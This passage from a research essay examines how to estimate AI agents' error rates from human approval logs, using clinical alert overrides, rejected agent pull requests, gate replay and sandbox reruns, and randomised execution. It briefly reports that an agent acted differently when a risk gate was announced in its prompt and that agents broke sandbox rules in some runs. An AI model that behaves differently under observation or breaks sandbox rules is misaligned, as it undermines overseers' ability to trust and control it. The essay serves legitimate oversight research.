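The most recent of these studies, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio's *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), also found generic reasons. It examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at a university hospital in Alabama in 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9%. Three reasons, none of which explains why the drug was safe for the patient, accounted for 87% of the overrides: "Interaction noted, will take precautions", "Chart Review: No action" and "Essential therapy, will take precautions".

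The hospital's prescription records often explained an override better than the written reason did. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. Only 0.4% of the overrides had the reason "Allergy information not correct", which a reviewer could have checked. Earlier doses don't prove that the patient had no reaction, and Masud and colleagues didn't review whether each override was appropriate.

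Agent evaluators may likewise find it easier to automatically collect the facts approvers are likely to rely on than to ask about them. If approvers often block a command because a release is under way, the organisation can attach the release calendar to every proposal. This works only for facts that are written down.

### Menus and time pressure

In the Riyadh hospitals, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. A doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make up nine milligrams of warfarin could set off several alerts with one prescription. At that rate, doctors can't write a considered reason for every alert. Doctors in Alabama told Masud and colleagues informally that they often anticipate false alarms and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

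The choice of options also shapes what doctors enter. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report on a hospital in Medina whose override reasons closely resembled those in the Harvard-affiliated practices. Doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. They chose "will monitor", "will adjust the dose" or "already tolerated" in 86% of overrides, gave no reason in 13%, and typed an explanation in fewer than 1%. Alanazi and colleagues conclude that the doctors were ready to deal with the consequences of most interactions. But nobody compared the answers with the charts, and doctors in the Harvard-affiliated practices kept only about a third of their promises to monitor.

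Free-text boxes have problems of their own. In *Utilizing a Human–Computer Interaction Approach*, a usability study of alerts about patients' genes and medication, one doctor didn't know what comment the designers wanted. This doctor had at first ignored the reason section because they had cancelled the order and saw no need to justify that. Another didn't see why anyone should write something after selecting "Will adjust dose".

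Some people do use the comment box to record the sort of fact an evaluator needs. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 60% of 1,243 alerts, mostly by choosing an intention such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". They also typed 98 comments, and a common theme was that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug. Some doctors instead wrote that another doctor was responsible or that the alert disrupted their work, neither of which affects whether the recommendation was right.

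A poor reason field may still be better than none. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, three clinicians reviewed 382 alerts from a system that never prompted physicians for reasons. They had to add a "nondecidable" category for cases they might not be able to judge from the medical records.

### Rejected pull requests

Coding agents provide a second test, because software projects discuss much of their work in public. An agent can submit its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Maintainers, who run the project, then merge or close it and may explain why in the comments. The AIDev dataset contains 932,791 agent-written pull requests from January to July 2025.

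Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, used the part of AIDev that covers GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. They counted every pull request closed without a merge as a rejection, and read the discussion of 109 rejections for each of five agents and for human developers.

| Author of the pull request | Number closed or merged | Accepted | Sampled rejections with no explanation |
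|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 20,993 | 85.8% | 82.6% |
| Human developers | 6,149 | 82.6% | 62.4% |
| Cursor | 1,347 | 74.6% | 82.6% |
| Claude Code | 380 | 71.3% | 49.5% |
| Devin | 4,673 | 55.5% | 49.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3,891 | 55.0% | 80.7% |

Across all six groups, 68% of the rejections had no explanation. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), an earlier study of Claude Code alone, found no explanation for 59 of 92 rejections (64%). Maintainers and contributors also closed most rejected human pull requests without explanation, so the practice isn't specific to AI. Some unexplained rejections were contributors closing their own pull requests on the day they opened them, rather than decisions by maintainers.

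When people did explain why they rejected an agent's work, they rarely said the code was broken. Nakashima and colleagues classified 9.2% of the agents' rejections as cases where the project chose another solution, 7.5% as inactive and 2.9% as experiments that nobody meant to merge. In only 1.1% did the code introduce a bug or break compatibility. Devin can close its own pull requests after a week without activity, and inactivity accounted for 32% of its rejections. Those rejections may not have involved a human decision.

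Other samples contain similar reasons. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejected pull requests and attributed 38% to abandonment by reviewers, 31% to matters such as duplicates, and 22% to the code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) includes 23 bug fixes where the agent's provider was at fault, for example because the user had reached a request limit, and three that the project considered low priority.

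### Rejections that aren't agent errors

An evaluator who counts every rejection as an agent error will therefore make the agent look worse than it is. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) estimated by how much in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* They started from 9,799 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars. Maintainers had rejected 37% of these, and the researchers inspected 353 of the rejections. They found a visible failure, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work, in 36% of the rejections they inspected. Another 31% were due to the project's workflow, and the remaining 33% had no visible reason. The share with no visible reason is lower than in the other studies partly because the researchers tried to exclude pull requests that only bots had reviewed, and accepted a failed automatic check as an explanation.

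Applying these shares to all 9,799 pull requests gives a range for the number that maintainers rejected because the agent had failed. The lower limit includes only visible failures, and the upper limit adds every unexplained rejection.

| | Rejected for any reason | Rejected for a visible failure | Including all unexplained rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 46% | 11% | 25% |
| OpenAI Codex | 29% | 14% | 24% |
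| All five agents | 37% | 13% | 25% |

Devin's rejection rate is 17 percentage points higher than Codex's, but the two ranges are almost the same. The difference could come entirely from how projects used the two agents. The ranges are rough because the samples are small (153 rejections for Devin and 113 for Codex). They also leave out faulty code that maintainers merged.

A rejection for a reason unrelated to error shouldn't count as a success either. Nobody found out whether a duplicate fix worked, so its outcome is missing. Leaving duplicates out does no harm if maintainers close them without regard to quality, but they may also judge quality without saying so. A maintainer who prefers another solution may have seen a flaw in the agent's, and reviewers may abandon pull requests that look like a lot of trouble.

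Long discussions don't always reveal why a pull request was closed. Peralta and colleagues describe one that Copilot submitted to Aspire, a Microsoft project. It was closed after extensive discussion, many changes and several rounds of automatic checks, none of which made the reason clear. The maintainers may have redirected their effort or changed their priorities, which they would have known from their own plans.

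### Maintainers who had to give reasons

In a METR experiment, four active maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests and explained every refusal. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-Bench coding test that people have checked for quality, and most of the submissions had passed its automated tests. The maintainers accepted each one or requested changes, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. When they requested changes, they recorded whether the main problem was that the code didn't work, broke something else or was of poor quality, and added written comments.

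METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR expressed the agents' results relative to that figure. On this scale, the share of solutions that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' pull requests that passed the tests.

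Because each refusal has a category, an evaluator can decide which ones to count as errors, which a bare "reject" would not allow. But even an explained refusal can be unreliable. The projects had once accepted all of the human-written changes, yet these maintainers wanted revisions to about a third of them. The maintainers had less information than usual, since METR couldn't run the projects' automatic checks on old versions of the code, and they may have had different standards from the colleagues who originally approved the changes. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

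METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that other maintainers rated highly, so their reasons were probably fuller than those in an ordinary log. A developer answering a permission prompt during her own work is in much the same position as the doctors in Riyadh.

### What a recorded reason can correct

How much a reason field helps depends on whether the evaluator can check the reasons given. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, the approver rejected 800 actions because she knew of a problem and 200 others at random. The logged error rate was 3.3% and the unsupervised rate was 7.8%. Suppose she now writes down the problem for each of the 800 and leaves the field blank for the other 200, and the evaluator assigns the logged error rate to the blank rejections.

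| What the evaluator does with the reasons | Estimated unsupervised error rate |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 3.3% |
| Counts every named problem as an error | 11.0% |
| Checks which named problems would have caused an error | 7.8% |
| Checks them, but half of the 800 rejections rest on hunches | 5.6% |

Accepting the reasons without checking them makes the agent look worse than it is, because 320 of the 800 actions would have been harmless despite the problem. Checking the reasons brings the estimate to the true rate, but this is possible only when they state a fact that someone else can look up, such as "the auditors need these rows".

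Much of the gap remains when the reason for an override is a hunch. The Riyadh menu had an option for hunches, "Physician Clinical Judgement", which doctors chose in 5% of overrides. Such an entry shows that the doctor relied on her own judgement, but it contains nothing to verify.

Reasons written after the decision are also of limited use. Doctors in the hospitals generally gave a reason after choosing to override, so they may have picked whichever option would close the window. A link to a message or ticket from before the decision is better evidence because the approver can't have invented it afterwards, although she may not have acted on it.

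Written reasons are missing most often for approvals. Explanations of pull requests mostly concern rejections, and 79% of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for or made changes. Notes on approvals would be especially valuable. In the example, the approver let 200 actions through despite knowing of a problem, and 120 of them went wrong. If she had noted the problem on those too, the log would show an error rate of 60% for approved actions with a known problem and 2% for the other approved actions. Weighting these rates by the 1,000 and 9,000 proposals in the two groups gives an overall error rate of 7.8%, without anyone having to check the rejected actions.

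Asking for a written reason at every approval would probably fail. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, so they would have to justify about 32 approvals for each rejection. An organisation could instead ask a yes-or-no question before the decision, and only for actions that could do serious damage: "Do you know of anything that counts against this action?" An engineer with a bad feeling could answer "yes" without putting it into words. However, she might be reluctant to answer "yes" and then approve the action, because the log would show that she had gone ahead despite her doubts.

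## Rerunning blocked actions, randomising approval and reusing old logs

A written reason may explain why an approver blocked an action, but it can't show what the action would have done. An organisation can find out by running blocked actions, either in a saved copy of the agent's environment or for real. One recent paper argues that neither is necessary, because human approval makes old records safe to reuse.

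### Replaying a log up to the first deviation

Zhao and colleagues designed AGENT-RISK for organisations that want to change how they control an agent but have logs only from the current arrangement. In their experiments, a second AI model gives each proposed command a risk score, and a gate blocks commands that score above a threshold. An analyst with the scores can calculate what a different gate would have decided at each step of an episode (one recorded run of the agent). The calculation ends at the first deviation, the step where the two gates first disagree, because the new gate would have changed the events logged after it.

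Suppose the old gate allowed everything, and the agent took four steps with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A new gate with a threshold of 0.94 would first differ from the old one at the third step. What we can still learn from the log depends on what the new gate does at that step.

| Case | What the new gate does | Where the outcome comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Decides as the old gate did at every step | The log |
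| Stop | Ends the episode at the first deviation | Harm before the stop, plus an assumed value for the stop itself |
| Continue | Decides differently, and the agent carries on | Similar logged cases, a new run or worst-case bounds |

Zhao and colleagues assume that stopping an agent causes no further harm, but the log can't be used to check this. Under that assumption, one gate had a harm rate of 3.9% in a log of 1,000 episodes. The gate would have stopped 372 of those episodes before any harm occurred. If one in six of the stopped episodes led to harm afterwards, perhaps because the agent had left a database half converted, the rate would be about 10%.

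The stop case also requires the log to record when each harm occurred. With 300 episodes, the 95% upper limit on harm was 6.4% when the log included this information and 15.9% when it did not.

### Two changes that the log couldn't settle

The main experiment was about retry gates, which refuse a command and let the agent try something else. Zhao and colleagues recorded 7,200 episodes in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with a gate that allowed every command. That log contained no refusals, so it couldn't show how the agent would respond to one.

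The researchers had also saved the sandbox state before every high-scoring step. For each new gate, they restored the state at its first refusal and ran only the rest of the episode. They then compared the results with live runs of both gates.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a refusal | 14% | 41% |
| Possible harm rate from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
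| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Their rule was to approve a gate if 95% limits put harm at no more than 25% and task success at no less than 37%. The log alone wasn't enough to decide on either gate. With the reruns, they rejected gate 1 and approved gate 2, the same decisions they reached with the live results. If they had used the shortcut of treating every refusal as the end of the episode and taken the resulting estimates at face value, they would have approved gate 1 and rejected gate 2.

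The reruns took 31,706 calls to the agent's model, about half as many as a live test would have needed to reach both decisions reliably. Zhao and colleagues chose the size of that live test afterwards, using the live results. The reruns also required an existing log, which had taken another 102,779 calls to produce. An organisation without a log would have needed less than half as many calls to test both gates live as to produce the log and do the reruns.

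Starting from the saved state matters too. In another experiment, one agent worked on a task and a second took over its files. The second agent broke the sandbox's rules in 11.5% of these runs and in about 12% of runs that started from a saved copy of the first agent's work. When it started with a clean workspace, it broke them in 17.8% of runs.

### Why a human approver is harder to replay

AGENT-RISK requires both the old and the new rule to give a definite answer from recorded inputs. A human approver doesn't meet this requirement. The developer who heard about the audit blocked the deletion that day, but she may allow it if an analyst shows her the same prompt a month later. The analyst therefore can't use a log made without an approver to calculate what the developer would have blocked, or one approver's log to calculate a colleague's decisions.

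Removing approval avoids part of this problem, because the log already shows that the old and new rules first disagree at the first rejection in each episode. Episodes without a rejection keep their logged outcomes. But every episode with a rejection falls into the continue case. The agent would have executed the blocked command and continued, and the log records neither step.

An analyst might use similar approved actions to estimate what the blocked ones would have done, but that requires a record of whatever affects the outcome. Zhao and colleagues give an extreme example in which an old gate blocks every proposal and a new one executes every proposal. Whether an action does damage depends on whether the agent's information is out of date, which the log doesn't record. The chance of damage under the new gate could be 10% or 90%, and the log would look the same.

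The organisation could instead save a copy of the environment at each permission prompt, delete the copy if the approver allows the action, and later run a sample of the blocked actions in the remaining copies. This doesn't put the live system at risk, so the sample can include actions that would be irreversible there.

However, a restored sandbox contains only what somebody saved. The copy of the customer table includes last year's rows but not the fact that auditors need them, so the deletion would run without any visible damage. In the experiments, an automatic checker counted four things as harm: network access, changes to files outside two folders, destructive commands outside those folders, and attempts to gain extra privileges. A technically correct deletion inside the permitted folders would have passed.

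In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, the approver rejected 1,000 actions, of which 484 would have been errors. She knew of a problem with 480 of those 484. If only a quarter of the 480 errors showed up in the sandbox, along with the other 4, the reruns would reveal 124 errors, and the estimated unsupervised error rate would be 4.2% instead of 7.8%. Reruns are most misleading for actions the approver blocked because of something she had heard elsewhere.

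Zhao and colleagues allow for imperfect restoration in their theory. Let m be the share of episodes whose outcome is still open, γ the largest error in a restored run's chance of harm, and ζ the gap between the true harm rate and the approval limit. If

mγ ≥ ζ,

no number of reruns can reliably distinguish a safe change from an unsafe one. For gate 2, m was about 35% and ζ about nine percentage points, so an error of 26 points would have been enough. In the approval example, the error is 36 points, because 48.4% of the rejected actions would have gone wrong for real but only 12.4% would in the sandbox.

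The experiments give little idea of how large this error is in practice. In all four comparisons, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than the reruns predicted, but the researchers checked only that they had restored the files correctly. Their tasks also had no auditors, colleagues or customers outside the sandbox. An organisation could reduce this error by asking someone who knows the wider situation to judge what each rerun did.

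### Executing a random share of proposals

Running an action for real exposes it to everything the sandbox leaves out. If software also randomly chooses which actions to run, the approver's knowledge can't influence which outcomes the organisation sees.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies how a company should choose actions if it wants to use the resulting log to evaluate other decision rules. The main example is a streaming service's home page, where the company sets the probability of recommending each item. The recommendation then depends only on the recorded context and chance, so unconfoundedness holds by construction.

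An organisation could do the same with an agent by executing some proposals without asking the approver. Let L = 1 if a lottery selects a proposal. L is independent of both U and Y, so

P(Y = 1 | L = 1) = P(Y = 1),

and the error rate among the selected proposals is an unbiased estimate of the unsupervised error rate.

In the example, 200 randomly selected proposals would contain about 16 errors, whereas the logged error rate of 3.3% implies six or seven. A sample of this size has roughly an 80% chance of showing that the logged rate is too low, but running it would cause about ten errors that the approver would have prevented. Estimating the error rate to within 0.8 percentage points would take about 4,300 proposals and add about 210 errors.

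The organisation could instead ask the approver first, then run a random sample of the actions she rejects. Overruling 200 of her 1,000 rejections gives the same estimate as checking 200 of them against later events, but about 97 of the overruled actions actually go wrong. Each overruled action counts for five rejections, which is importance weighting with probabilities that the organisation set itself.

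| Method | Errors added to the live system | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun 200 rejected actions in a sandbox that reveals a quarter of the known problems | 0 | 4.2% |
| Execute 4,300 random proposals without asking | about 210 | 7.8% |
| Overrule 200 random rejections | about 97 | 7.8% |

Overruling rejections is as precise as the larger lottery because the log already contains the outcomes of approved actions. Douglas and colleagues find a similar advantage in choosing carefully what to randomise. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, a log of 1,000 observations that concentrated on promising items was as accurate as one of 100,000 that treated all items equally. But equal probabilities protect best against the worst case if a company knows nothing in advance about the outcomes or the rule it will want to evaluate.

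The advantage grows when approvers reject few actions. Suppose, as in the Claude Code example, that users approve 97% of prompts, 0.5% of approved actions go wrong, and users catch 13.6% of errors. Showing that the logged error rate is too low would take more than 100,000 executions without approval, but only about 270 overruled rejections. The logged rate would be only 0.06 percentage points too low, which might not justify either experiment.

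Overruling an approver means executing an action that she has just warned against. An approver who knows she can be overruled might stop taking her decisions seriously, or contact a colleague to prevent the action some other way. If the lottery takes place before the approver is prompted, nobody has given a warning, but the organisation never learns what she would have done.

### Irreversible actions and whole sessions

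Randomising approval is acceptable only for actions whose effects the organisation can undo, and a technical way to reverse the action may not be enough. A backup can restore the deleted rows, but it can't undo conclusions the auditors have already drawn from the incomplete table. An email to a customer or a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to take back.

If the lottery excludes irreversible actions, it doesn't estimate their error rate. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 proposals are reversible, and the lottery puts their unsupervised error rate at 5%. The approver rejects 400 of the other 1,000, and 12 of the 600 she allows go wrong. The unsupervised error rate for all 10,000 proposals could then be anywhere from 4.6%, if none of the 400 rejected actions would have gone wrong, to 8.6%, if all of them would have. Applying the 5% rate to those 400 would be a guess, and approvers may well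 know more about the actions that worry them most. For the rejected irreversible actions, the organisation has to rely on reruns, later events or worst-case bounds.

Single executions also don't show how a whole session would go without approval. The agent might notice and repair an unsupervised mistake, or build further work on it. To find out, the organisation would have to select whole sessions at random, and each session would count as one observation.

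The agent might also behave differently if it knew that nobody was checking. When Zhao and colleagues announced a gate in the agent's prompt, the gate ended 181 of 400 episodes, compared with 153 when they didn't mention it. They can't tell whether the agent was reacting to the gate or just to the different wording, but either way the prediction from the log made without the announcement was wrong.

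### The claim that approval makes old data reusable

Miroshnichenko (2026) argues the opposite in *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing*. In the paper, a program recommends a nightly price for a holiday rental, and a manager accepts or changes it. The program is a contextual bandit, which learns by trying actions in different circumstances and observing the results. A small property has so few bookings that learning from scratch could take two or three years, so Miroshnichenko wants to start the program with old pricing records.

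Those records come from a different pricing system, which would normally call for importance weighting. The paper's "structural equivalence" theorem claims that human approval removes the need for it. If the same manager approves prices in the same way in both periods, then

P_old(a | x) = P_new(a | x),

where a is the price that guests see and x is the recorded context, such as the day of the week and how full the market is. Miroshnichenko concludes that the program can treat the old records as if they were its own experience.

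The data cover 1,461 nights at one two-room property, of which 85 were booked. The paper reports that old records cut the initial learning period from about 150 booked nights to about 30. After 200 simulated nights, a program that used the old records had lost 6.4% less revenue to suboptimal prices than one that started from scratch. A program that used importance weighting did worse than both. Weighting can waste data, and Miroshnichenko estimates that here it would make about 1,097 nights only as informative as 52.

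The theorem, however, doesn't follow from the paper's own model of approval. If the manager accepts a recommendation with probability p(x) and otherwise charges her preferred price h(x), then

P(a | x) = p(x)·π(a | x) + (1 − p(x))·1[a = h(x)],

where π(a | x) is the probability that the program recommends a, and the last factor is 1 if a is the manager's preferred price and 0 if not. The program's recommendations are still in the formula. Suppose the old system always recommends the standard price, and the manager accepts 80% of the time and otherwise charges a premium. Guests see the standard price on 80% of nights. If a new program recommends a discount half the time, that share falls to 40%, although the manager's habits are the same.

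The paper's appendix acknowledges that the two distributions are equal only if the old and new recommendations are also equal, "which need not hold in general". With agents, the proposals can change completely. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs from 99 logged episodes, it reproduced none of those episodes.

Miroshnichenko also offers a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as evidence of a match. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. A caption in the paper reads "KS test p = 0.000 indicating strong match", but a p-value that rounds to zero is strong evidence that the distributions differ. The test would also give 0.000 with 100 nights from each system in the example above. Unless the number is a misprint, the paper's data contradict the theorem.

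The appendix falls back on a weaker claim, that old records are a valid starting point if both systems choose from the same set of prices and the manager's habits stay the same. This has some merit if her decisions depend only on the recorded context, because the results of a given price in a given context would then be fair evidence for any pricing rule, even one that recommends different prices. But this would follow from unconfoundedness, an assumption built into the model by making p and h depend on x alone, and having a human approver does not make that assumption true.

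For example, 100 nights might look the same in the records, while the manager knows that 20 of them have a concert nearby. She charges one and a half times the standard price on those 20 nights, and guests book 16 of them. She charges the standard price on the other 80, and guests book 24. In the records, nights at the higher price earn four times as much on average. But if guests would book only 10% of ordinary nights at the higher price, and 90% of concert nights at the standard price, charging the higher price every night would bring in 24 bookings. Those would earn as much as 36 bookings at the standard price. Charging the standard price every night would earn more, because it would bring in 42 bookings.

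Miroshnichenko's simulation can't rule this out, because it evaluates the program using a model of demand fitted to the old records. Any confounding in those records would also affect the model. Miroshnichenko acknowledges that this may be circular and that a prospective experiment would avoid the problem.

The paper extends its claim to other fields where people must approve decisions, including drug dosing and lending, and calls mandatory oversight "a statistical asset". It lists tool use by language models as future work. Drug dosing is a poor candidate for this claim because doctors' unrecorded judgement of severity can greatly distort estimates from sepsis records.

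Approval of an agent's actions raises a further difficulty because a blocked command has no outcome. When a manager rejects a price, she sets another one and guests respond to it, so every night has an outcome. Even if the theorem were correct for approval logs, it would apply only while the same approver was making the decisions, so it couldn't help an organisation decide whether to remove that approver.
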